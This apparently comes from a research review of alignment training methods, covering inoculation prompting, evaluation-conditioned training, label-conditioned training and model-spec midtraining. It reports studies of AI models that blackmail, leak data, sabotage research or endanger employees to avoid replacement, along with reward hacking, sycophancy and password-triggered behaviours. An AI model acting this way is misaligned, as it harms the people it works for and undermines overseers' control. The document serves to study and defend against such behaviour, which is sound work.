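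The effect also depends on which model wrote the training responses. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by a Qwen model. Both models had received the inoculation prompt when they wrote the answers. When that prompt was restored after training, about 12% of answers were misaligned in the model trained on its own answers, compared with about 22% in the one trained on Qwen's. In the model trained on its own answers, a similar prompt and one with the opposite meaning caused no misalignment.

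The explanation based on meaning predicts an improvement here, because a model's own responses to an instruction should be the ones it predicts best. That explanation doesn't readily account for the remaining 12%. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers, however, brought no improvement. In other runs, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### Showing the model where the behaviour stops

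In ordinary inoculation prompting, every training example contains the instruction, so no example shows how to respond without it. How the model generalizes to prompts without the instruction may depend on the instruction's meaning, its form or the rest of the prompt, which could be why the results vary so much.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add examples that show the model the difference between the wanted and unwanted traits. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of clean responses that have the wanted trait without the unwanted one, which in one case were French responses without capitals. The clean responses appear under many different prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and sentences that forbid the unwanted trait. All the other responses keep the inoculation prompt.

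The researchers tested six combinations of models and traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Only 5% of the data was clean responses, which the researchers repeated until they filled a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait appeared much less often under prompts that didn't request it than it did with ordinary inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three cases with harmful advice.

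Part of the benefit could have come from more training on clean responses. To check this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean responses just as often in a comparison run but put the inoculation prompt before all of them. That helped, but less than the varied prompts did, so the way prompts were paired with responses also mattered.

The training included sentences that forbid the unwanted trait, so the models' good behaviour with such sentences does not show that they would have understood a prohibition without that training. But the trait was also rarer under kinds of prompt that the training left out, so the models had learned more than a list of safe sentences.

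When responses with the unwanted trait were mistakenly included among the clean ones, the trait spread to ordinary prompts. Clean responses mistakenly paired with the inoculation prompt did little harm, so a developer who isn't sure whether a response is clean should leave it with that prompt.

The models still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt asked for it outright. Replacing some of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced this behavior roughly in proportion to the share replaced, up to 50%, the largest share tested.

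They also tied the unwanted trait to a password. In training, they paired bad responses with the inoculation prompt and the correct password, and some clean responses with the same prompt and a wrong password. After training, even the most effective wrong or altered password brought out much less of the trait than the correct one. The correct password also had much less effect without the inoculation prompt.

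So an arbitrary string can control a behaviour quite precisely if the training data shows what should happen both with and without it. Tan and colleagues had also trained a model on insecure code with a trigger string and secure code without one, and the model was misaligned only when the string was present. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, every example was evil, so nothing in the data tied the evil to the random sentence in the prompt, and the model behaved much the same with or without that sentence.

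## 2022 to 2026: labels that describe the evaluator

A password can switch a trained behaviour on and off if the training data shows both cases. Several alignment methods similarly label each training text by its quality, train the model on both good and bad texts, and then prompt it with the label for good text. In 2022 these labels were new tokens with no meaning of their own, and by 2025 some were sentences of feedback. Evaluation-conditioned training, which dates from August 2026, uses labels that describe the evaluator instead of the text. The label used in deployment describes a better evaluator than any in training, so the method depends on the model responding well to a label it wasn't trained on.

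### Tokens for good and bad text

*Quark* (2022) adds a new token to a model's vocabulary for each level of reward. The model writes texts, a program scores them, and training teaches the model to associate each token with texts at that level. To get high-scoring text, a developer puts the token for the highest level in front of the prompt.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used only two tokens, one for good text and one for bad, but used them from the start of pretraining, in models with 124 million weights. In one experiment, a classifier scored every training sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put the "good" token before each sentence that scored low enough and the "bad" token before the rest. When prompted with the good token, the model wrote text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model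 with ordinary pretraining. It also did about as well as the ordinary model on standard language tasks.

The good token has no connection to the English word "good". A model has no associations for any token when pretraining begins, so this one could only come to mean "passed the threshold". Korbak and colleagues also added the tokens to models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. They gave both tokens nearly the same starting values, the average of all other tokens' values plus a little random noise, so neither token started with a useful meaning.

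Opaque indices are enough for this purpose because the training data contains many examples of good text, and the developer only wants more text like it. But the developer can't use the good token to request anything better than the classifier can recognise. If the classifier misses subtle insults, they appear in the training data under the good token, and the model learns to write them.

### Replacing the tokens with words

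Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, used ordinary words as labels. They put two answers to the same question into one training text, with a phrase such as "a bad answer is" before one and "a good answer is" before the other. People who compared summaries preferred this method's 42.3% of the time and those of a model trained with single quality tokens 29.6% of the time. The words may not explain the difference, because the new method also trained the model on worse and better answers side by side.

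Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. They divided texts into five levels of reward, as *Quark* does, but named the levels in English, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" for toxicity and from "Horrible" to "Excellent" for summaries.

| Measure | New tokens | English words |
|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity among 25 continuations, on average | 0.148 | 0.082 |
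| The same, with writing prompts from outside the training data | 0.193 | 0.113 |
| Reward for summaries | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| How often GPT-4 preferred the summary to one from a standard reinforcement learning method | 36% | 50% |

The toxicity figures for tokens come from a model that *Quark*'s developers trained, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. The comparison of summaries is fairer, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained both models themselves. The two models reached similar rewards, but the one with English labels learned much faster. In the fine-tuning experiments with answer words, meaningful words also helped most early in training.

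When GPT-3.5 wrote longer, free-form comments on each summary instead of choosing from a fixed list, the model's reward fell slightly after training on them, from 2.89 to 2.82, possibly because such comments rarely repeat. A model can learn what "Excellent" stands for from thousands of examples, but it has to understand a comment it sees only once.

### Training on whole comments

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, made free comments work with a newer model. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. A policy, in reinforcement learning, is whatever determines a model's responses, and this one depends on the feedback that the response is supposed to receive. Its target is

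$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $o$ to question $x$, and $p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that a reviewer who sees that response writes comment $c$.

Suppose the original model answers a question well 20% of the time and badly 80% of the time. A reviewer describes 90% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones as "correct and clear". Good answers with that description then make up 18% of all answers, and bad answers with it make up 4%. A model that has learned the target and is prompted with "correct and clear" should therefore answer well about 82% of the time (18 out of 22).

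The researchers don't have to calculate these probabilities. They collect responses and comments, put each comment before its question, and train the model to predict the response by maximising the average of $\log \pi(o \mid x, c)$. With enough data, this leads to the target for comments that occur in the training data, but the formula doesn't constrain how the model responds to other comments.

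A second stage trains the model on its own responses. The model answers a prompt that includes a positive comment, a reviewer writes a new comment on the answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the new comment. If the positive comment was "correct and clear" but the answer contains a mistake, the model trains on that answer with a comment that criticises the mistake.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pretrained, and had GPT-5-nano write the comments. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that reduces feedback to a score, reached 38.4%. On general reasoning, the method reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method based on scores. Comments worked about as well as scores here, although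 GPT-5-nano was given the correct final answer before it wrote them.

### Mixed feedback

Much real feedback contains both praise and criticism. Luo and colleagues give the example of one response that is redundant but correct and another that is compact but full of typos. A scoring system might give both 0.8, and the model would get no information about how they differ. If it were trained on the comments themselves, it could learn what "correct" and "compact" each imply and combine them, even if responses with both qualities are rare. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing because it was trained on pictures of bananas on tables and people surfing.

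A comment that praises every quality would then be like the empty cell in the grid of film reviewers, where the model has to combine familiar words in a new way. But that cell wasn't empty in the experiments, because the researchers drew the comments for the maths tests from a pool of positive comments in the training data. To test the banana argument, they would have to remove every wholly positive comment from training and then use one in the prompt.

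They did show that the comment in the prompt has a strong effect. The table gives results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, for four comments from the training data:

| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy | Responses with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct overall, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct and clear, but with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
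| Entirely negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model, without this training, scored between 76% and 78% whatever the comment was.

The comment about superfluous code also describes the answer as correct, yet accuracy was nearly 15 points lower than with the entirely positive comment. If the model had followed both parts of the comment, it would have added code without losing accuracy. It may instead have learned that comments mentioning code tend to accompany weaker answers. With only one comment of each kind, this is weak evidence that the model responds partly to the kind of answer a comment usually accompanies, not just to the comment's meaning.

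Praise for conciseness made the model's answers shorter, which led to more such praise, and the answers kept shrinking in the second stage. Removing comments about length stopped this.

Other recent methods use comments only during training, so the trained models don't depend on how they interpret a label. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, notes that early studies used critiques to get better answers and then trained on the answers alone. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains a model to produce improved responses without feedback in its prompt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains the model to predict the feedback.

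### Describing a better evaluator

A comment is only as reliable as the reviewer who wrote it. If every reviewer overlooks the same kind of mistake, responses with that mistake will receive the best comments, and a model that generates responses to match those comments will keep making the mistake.

Harris and colleagues try to get around this by giving each training example a condition label that describes how its evaluator judges, including the evaluator's weaknesses. The model can then learn how the rewarded behaviour changes from one evaluator to another. In deployment, the label describes an evaluator without those weaknesses, and they hope the model will behave as such an evaluator would want.

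The researchers' forum post, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, gives two premises for this. The first is that developers find it easier to describe their feedback accurately than to give feedback that reflects exactly what they want. The second is that a capable model already knows enough about good behaviour to act on a description of a better evaluator.

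One objection is that the descriptions will contain mistakes too, and the model will learn to exploit them. Harris and colleagues accept this, but argue that a description is easier to get right and that the method only has to improve on ordinary training. Their argument is weakest where developers don't know about a flaw in their own feedback and so can't describe it.

To use inoculation prompting, a developer has to know in advance which bad behaviour will arise. According to the forum post, evaluation-conditioned training only requires them to know the evaluation criteria.

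### The political experiment

In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on slanted political responses could become more even-handed. They wrote 3,240 pairs of requests, each with one request from a progressive position and one from a conservative position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them under four editorial profiles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. It gave progressive requests strong responses under the progressive profiles and weak ones under the conservative profiles, and did the reverse for conservative requests.

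The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these responses in three ways. One version had no labels, one had the correct profile in each prompt, and one had a profile chosen at random. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs. The models trained with labels now received one that had not appeared in training, "UNBIASED", followed by a sentence about treating all political perspectives with equal intellectual rigour. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether a model had treated the two sides of each pair alike. The results are averages over five training runs:

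| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the "UNBIASED" label | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Training with correct labels prevented a little under half of the damage the slanted data did to even-handedness. A developer with access to the original model would have done better not to train it at all. Harris and colleagues answer that the experiment imitates a situation in which only biased data exists, and that the original model never saw this data. That's reasonable for a first demonstration, but it means the experiment shows that the model recovered an ability it already had, not that it reached a standard of behaviour beyond anything the developers could produce.

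The scores near 50% may reflect chance. A model with no labels, or random ones, can't tell whether a request should get a strong or a weak response. If it picks one at random each time, the two responses in a pair will match about half the time. A model could then raise its score by answering every request properly, without learning anything about political balance. The low rate of refusals with correct labels fits this explanation, since a refusal is an extremely weak response.

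The judge, Claude Haiku, may also have influenced the scores, because it is closely related to the model that wrote the training responses. For that reason, Harris and colleagues treat the results as showing only the direction of the effect.

### The arithmetic experiment

The other experiment dealt with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, which is wrong half the time, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must reply that it is correct or incorrect. The reward depends on a number $s$, which represents how easily the evaluator accepts false agreement:

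| Model's reply | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | the larger of 1 and $s$ | $s$ |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave $s$ as a percentage of 1.5, in the form "Suggestibility Level = 80%", so the training labels ran from 33% to 100%.

Suppose a user says that 4 + 5 is 11. With a label of 80%, $s$ is 1.2, so the model gets a reward of 1.2 for agreeing and 1 for correcting the user. With a label of 50%, $s$ is 0.75, so correcting the user gets the higher reward. In the final test the label was 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives no reward for false agreement.

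Across nine training runs of each kind, the results were:

| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% ± 2.3 | 51.5% ± 2.8 |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% ± 5.0 | 48.4% ± 5.6 |
| Correct labels | 21.6% ± 15.8 | 73.8% ± 19.3 |
| No fine-tuning | 47.4% | 52.6% |

Harris and colleagues call false agreement a false-positive rate, but the figures look like shares of all answers, because false agreement and accuracy add up to exactly 100% for the model without fine-tuning. Since only about half of the users' answers were wrong, 47% false agreement means the model accepted nearly every wrong answer.

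Training without useful labels didn't help because the average value of $s$ was 1. A model that couldn't tell evaluators apart got the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for correcting it, so the reward gave it no incentive to check the sum.

The spread for correct labels is large because three of the nine runs failed, leaving those models about as sycophantic as before. If false agreement stayed near 47% in the failed runs, it averaged about 9% in the other six. According to the forum post, an earlier version of this experiment also needed careful tuning. This included putting the label in bold type and adding a bonus for varied answers, which kept the model from settling early on a strategy that ignored the label.

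The 0% label was new, but it didn't require new behaviour. Correcting the user already earned the highest reward at every training label below 67%, which covers about half of the training range. A developer could have rewarded the same honest answers by training only with the strictest available evaluators. According to the forum post, this makes the experiment a weaker argument for the method than the political experiment.

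The 0% label was also less isolated from training than it seems. Every 50 steps, the researchers tested the model at $s = 0.25$, which is outside the training range, and used the result to choose which saved version to keep. A developer without a strict evaluator couldn't choose a version this way.

The method can also make a model behave worse under weak supervision. In a test with many different labels, the models trained with correct labels agreed with more wrong answers when the label described a more permissive evaluator. This result gives some support to a commenter's warning on the forum post that such a model might become better at exploiting weak monitors.

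### What the shuffled labels show

In both experiments, models trained with correct labels did much better than models trained with shuffled ones. In the political experiment, both kinds of model trained on the same responses. In the arithmetic experiment, each model trained on its own replies, but the kind of problems and the reward rule were the same. The correct and shuffled labels also used the same texts, so the set-ups differed only in whether each label matched its example. That match must have caused the improvement, since longer prompts or the mere presence of political words can't explain it.

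Like any shuffled-label control, the comparison doesn't show that the model used the meaning of the labels. If Harris and colleagues had replaced the four editorial profiles with four arbitrary codes, the model would still have learned to produce four different slants from correctly assigned codes, but not from shuffled ones.

The final test used a new label, which makes meaning a more plausible explanation, because training didn't show the model what to do with "UNBIASED" or 0%. But at least two other explanations would also fit the results. Harris and colleagues don't propose either one, but both can be inferred from how they set up the experiments.

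### An unfamiliar label might release the model

The model may have learned to show a slant only when its prompt contains one of the four training profiles. Any other label would then not trigger the slant, and some of the model's original behaviour would return. This would be conditionalization, which also complicates the results of inoculation prompting. "UNBIASED" would work because it is unfamiliar, and a description of an evaluator who likes short paragraphs might work equally well.

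Training with shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, because the model learns that the profile in the prompt is unrelated to the response. Its slants therefore can't become tied to particular profiles, and a new label would have none to release.

The forum post contains a little evidence for the idea. In an earlier version of the political experiment, with a 3-billion-weight Llama model and news articles, correct labels lowered bias scores by 53.9% compared with no labels and by 41.8% compared with shuffled labels. If both figures compare averages, the model with shuffled labels was about 21% less biased than the one with no labels. Its training labels were useless, so some of the benefit came from adding the new label to the prompt. This difference did not appear in the later experiment.

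The original model refused 8.7% of requests, so a simple return to its behaviour should have raised the number of refusals. Instead, the model with correct labels refused only 0.5%, fewer than the one without labels. A partial return is still possible, because all three fine-tuned versions refused less often than the original model. An unfamiliar label might remove the slants that the model learned in fine-tuning but not its greater readiness to answer.

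### The percentage might work as a bare number

In the arithmetic experiment, the model could have learned that smaller numbers go with more corrections and continued the pattern down to 0%. This would require using the fact that 0 is less than 33, but not the meaning of "suggestibility". The same training with a meaningless name for the scale might have produced the same model.

Harris and colleagues tried words in place of numbers. According to the forum post, labels such as "very high" and "medium" also generalised fairly well, though a few separate categories tended to work less well than a fine scale. Like numbers, these words have an order, so a model could extend the pattern from "high" and "medium" to "low" without knowing what the scale measures.

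### The missing controls

Three further experiments would separate these explanations from the use of meaning:

| Control | Result if the label's meaning matters | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the four profiles with consistent codes in training, and deploy with a fifth code | Fewer even-handed pairs than with "UNBIASED" | About as many |
| Train with the normal profiles, and deploy with a new label that has nothing to do with politics | Fewer even-handed pairs than with "UNBIASED" | About as many |
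| Write "Parameter Q" in place of "Suggestibility Level" in both training and deployment | More false agreement at 0% | About the same |

As in tests with answer words, each control should use several codes or labels. The third control would also need many training runs, because with three failures in nine runs, a difference of one or two failures could easily be mistaken for an effect of the name.

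Even if the fine-tuned model did clearly better with "UNBIASED" than with an irrelevant label, it might not have learned anything from the descriptions of biased evaluators. The label comes with a sentence that reads like an ordinary instruction to be fair, which the original model already follows well, and the fine-tuned model might just be following that instruction. The researchers could check this by giving the same sentence to the model trained without labels, as a commenter on the forum post requested.

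The same commenter asked for a comparison between meaningful labels and non-semantic ones, such as random IDs, to test whether the model understands the descriptions. One of the researchers called the idea interesting and suggested framing it as arbitrary versus meaningful labels. The August 2026 paper doesn't include the comparison.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document in pretraining. They removed the names for the last 10% of training so that the model could also work without them. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, this raised the average score on ten tests from 55.7 to 56.7. As a control, they replaced each website name with its own random string, and the score was also 56.7. Marking which documents came from the same website was therefore enough to produce the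 gain, and the names' meaning added nothing to the average score.

Two other studies of pretraining fit this result. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that website addresses sped up pretraining but labels for quality or broad topic didn't. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels helped. Labels that sort text into many small groups seem more useful than labels for whether the text is good.

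However, Gao and colleagues could also steer the model trained with real names by inventing a website name for each test, such as one that suggested a fact quiz. These names raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but raised an ordinary model's score by only 0.1. A random string for a new website couldn't have given the model any information about quizzes, so the meaning of the names may have mattered here even though it hadn't mattered for the general benefit of training.

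The gain is only half a point from a single training run, and Gao and colleagues didn't try a made-up name with no relevant meaning. Still, their work shows why evaluation-conditioned training needs controls both during training and when a developer writes a new label. A label's meaning can be useful at the second stage even if it made no difference at the first.

### Would a model believe the label?

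Even if the controls show that the model uses the meaning of its labels, it could understand a description of a perfect evaluator and still not act on it. The forum post calls this objection "roll to disbelieve". A capable model may know a lot about how developers really evaluate it, and may use each label only to work out which real evaluator it is facing. The description used in deployment matches no real evaluator, so the model might behave as it would for the most similar one it has encountered.

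Harris and colleagues reply that a model will probably use the label's literal meaning to some extent, because it is usually uncertain how its answers will be judged, and any label that reduces this uncertainty is worth using. They also argue that the two ways of using a label don't conflict. When a description doesn't match a known evaluator, the model has more reason to rely on the description's meaning. They are uncertain about this and think it deserves more attention.

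The reply makes it plausible that a label has some influence, but not that the influence would persist despite strong evidence against the label. Labels in training are accurate, which gives a model reason to rely on them. But a model that can detect deployment may also detect that nobody is checking its answers, even if the label describes a strict evaluator.

Neither experiment tests the objection. In the arithmetic experiment, a model that disbelieved the 0% label and assumed the strictest evaluator from training would still correct the user, because that evaluator also rewarded corrections. The political experiment had no evaluator for the model to believe in, because the model learned to imitate responses that Claude had written under each profile, and nothing scored its own attempts.

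A stricter version of the arithmetic experiment would use only labels above 67% in training, so that agreeing with a wrong answer always earned the most reward. A model that treated the 0% label as false would then keep agreeing, and a model that treated the percentage as a bare number would have no trend to extend to 0%. Only a model that used the label's meaning would be expected to start correcting users. The test would be hard to pass because the best response would be the same for every training label, so the model might learn to ignore the labels.

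## 2026: training on written specifications and reasons

A label such as "UNBIASED" conveys a standard in a word or a sentence. Developers can also explain the standard at length in a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why, and train the model on text derived from it. They want the model to behave well even in situations that neither the spec nor the training examples mention, so they rely on the spec's meaning much as they would rely on the meaning of a held-out label.

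Anthropic calls its spec a constitution. It published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Claude writes much of the training material: texts that help later models learn the constitution, conversations where it might apply, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one explains its reasons, because Anthropic expects a model that understands them to handle unfamiliar situations better than one that applies rules mechanically. The new constitution keeps some fixed rules for especially high-stakes cases, such as requests for help with a biological attack.

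### Reading about the spec before fine-tuning

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They wrote a spec, generated a large, varied set of documents discussing it, and trained the model on these documents in the same way as on ordinary pretraining text. The model then went through the usual alignment fine-tuning, on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

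The documents are meant to solve the problem that a few examples can fit several different rules, which Schick and Schütze had illustrated with their pizza reviews. Li and colleagues demonstrated it with fine-tuning data containing chats in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it favours affordable things, because it favours American things, or just because it prefers those cheeses.

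The researchers wrote one spec that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents and general instruction training but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

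The cheese chats were identical and didn't cover art or politics, so each model could only have produced this result by using what it had learned from text about which items count as affordable or which opinions count as pro-American. An opaque index would not have been enough to produce it.

The result doesn't show that the models understood affordability as the *reason* for the cheese preferences, though. The documents repeatedly mention the cheeses and affordability together, so training may just have linked the two topics. Strengthening the preference for cream cheese would then also strengthen the preference for cheap things.

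Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, similarly interpret the cheese experiment as a case where documents linked unrelated traits. They created another such link by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 documents that describe reward hackers as favouring consequentialist answers to ethical questions (answers that judge actions by their outcomes). When the model later learned to reward hack, it gave such answers much more often. Neither the documents nor the reward hacking had this effect alone.

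Documents were much less successful at breaking an existing link. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the model spoke favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to hack without reading the documents. Inoculation prompting with a similar message did work.

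Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment despite carrying the opposite message. If that's right, mentioning two topics together in a text can affect a model more than the text's message about them. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they used only one model and one set of coding tasks.

### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested whether their method reduces agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent harms people or its employer to protect itself or its goals. In the tests, the model handles a company's email and learns that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or endangering an employee.

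The spec for this experiment explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations, with no email or other tools. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
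| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone reduced misalignment far less than combining them with fine-tuning. The documents also reduced the number of conversations the models needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to match the results of fine-tuning alone. For Qwen3, fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning matched the combination only at the largest training sizes, where both methods brought misalignment close to zero.

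In the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers explained that they normally train a model on the documents before it learns to act as an assistant. For the misalignment tests, they instead used models that had already learned this, to see whether the method would help finished products.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) examined the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues released. Averaged over two scenarios, the model with the documents misbehaved 4.3% of the time, and the one with fine-tuning alone 12.3%. The whole improvement came from the data-leak scenario, where the rate fell from 20% to zero. In the scenario where the model could let someone die, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

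They then trained both models further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the fine-tuned model had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen3, while the model also trained on the documents had lost 39%. The comparison used one run per model, but the result agrees with earlier work cited in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). That work found that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour and has much less effect on behaviour learned in pretraining.

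### Do explanations improve a set of rules?

If reasons help because models understand them, a spec with reasons should work better than one without. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third divided the rules into many detailed subrules, which made it as long as the one with explanations. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each.

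Explanations and subrules both lowered misalignment. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The two longer specs were the same length, so length can't explain the difference between them. But subrules also helped, so some of the improvement over bare rules probably came from greater detail rather than from reasons.

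Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from reasons when they tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They gave every model the same five rules. One constitution offered no reasons, another stated the rules applied because it assigned them, and a third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to be pro-American. Its reason for avoiding harm, for instance, was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

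The models learned these justifications. When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with pro-American reasons cited benefits to America. But after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, all three models were about equally harmful and about equally likely to argue that the rule against harm didn't apply.

The later training also often weakened the pro-American preference. If the rule against harm had depended on that preference, the third model should have become more willing to break the rule than the others, but it did not consistently do so. The model may have learned to state the reason for the rule without the rule coming to depend on it.

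The disagreement with Li and colleagues may have more to do with which reasons were used than with whether giving reasons helps in general. National advantage is a rather indirect reason not to help someone hurt people, whereas Li and colleagues' explanations dealt directly with the temptations in their tests. Khursheed and colleagues also deliberately rewarded rule-breaking, which is a much harder test. They trained only one model on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

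### Good actions with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on examples that also explain the behaviour. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

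The researchers first generated about 10,000 similar situations and kept only responses in which the model resisted the temptation. Although these examples closely resembled the test, training on them lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, act openly and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The model still did the right thing in every example, but it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

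The result was similar when every dataset contained 8,000 examples, so the gain didn't come from having more data. But the responses Kutasov and colleagues got with the instruction were better in general, and explicit reasons were one part of the improvement. In one response written without the instruction, for example, the model refuses to sabotage a competitor but spends much of its answer on why the competitor is dangerous. In the response written with the instruction, the model is more open about the problem and looks for proper channels.

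Their "difficult advice" dataset was less like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, an engineer at a power company wants to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but declines to choose a threshold, on the grounds that the company's staff should make that decision.

Training on this dataset of 3 million tokens resulted in misalignment of around 1%, about the same as training on roughly 85 million tokens of situations that resembled the test. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

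The quality of the advice was essential. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, training on the same dilemmas lowered misalignment only from 22% to 19%. However, the rewriting changed both the recommendations and the reasons for them, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

De la Fuente and Conmy tried to isolate the effect of a reason in a much simpler task. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths:

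| Text added to each training response | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The neutral sentence described the question as one of a larger set and didn't mention boxes. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates of about 20% to 45%. So a sentence with no relevant meaning could produce most of the effect of a "reason", although the relevant sentence worked best.

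De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the effect of the neutral sentence. The model may have learned to start every answer with that sentence, which then triggered the box. The "reason" also only describes a habit and doesn't explain why anyone would want boxed answers.

The researchers came closer to testing real reasons when they used training advice that takes animal suffering into account. In the comparison data, they kept the practical recommendations but replaced the reasons about animals with ordinary practical ones. The resulting model expressed less concern for animals, which is unsurprising because the judge scored expressions of concern and the researchers had removed most of those expressions from its training data. Testing what the models recommend would better show whether they had learned to act on the reasons.

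### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. The texts weren't written to deal with blackmail or similar tests. After the same general chat training, a model trained on a large set of these texts blackmailed someone in 19% of tests, compared with 65% for a model trained without them.

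The stories address a problem that resembles conditionalization. In a variant of the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour evidently depended partly on the name. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the name is different, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and does what an AI in science fiction would do. Stories about well-behaved AI might change how the model expects an AI to behave.

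It isn't clear which parts of the stories matter. Many show characters managing self-criticism or staying calm in difficult conversations, but Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. That would mean that the model had learned a general association between AI and good conduct, and that the particular lessons added little.

The documents taught models the content of the constitution. Models that recalled more of it also tended to blackmail less, although more training could have improved both. The advantage persisted when Kutasov and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

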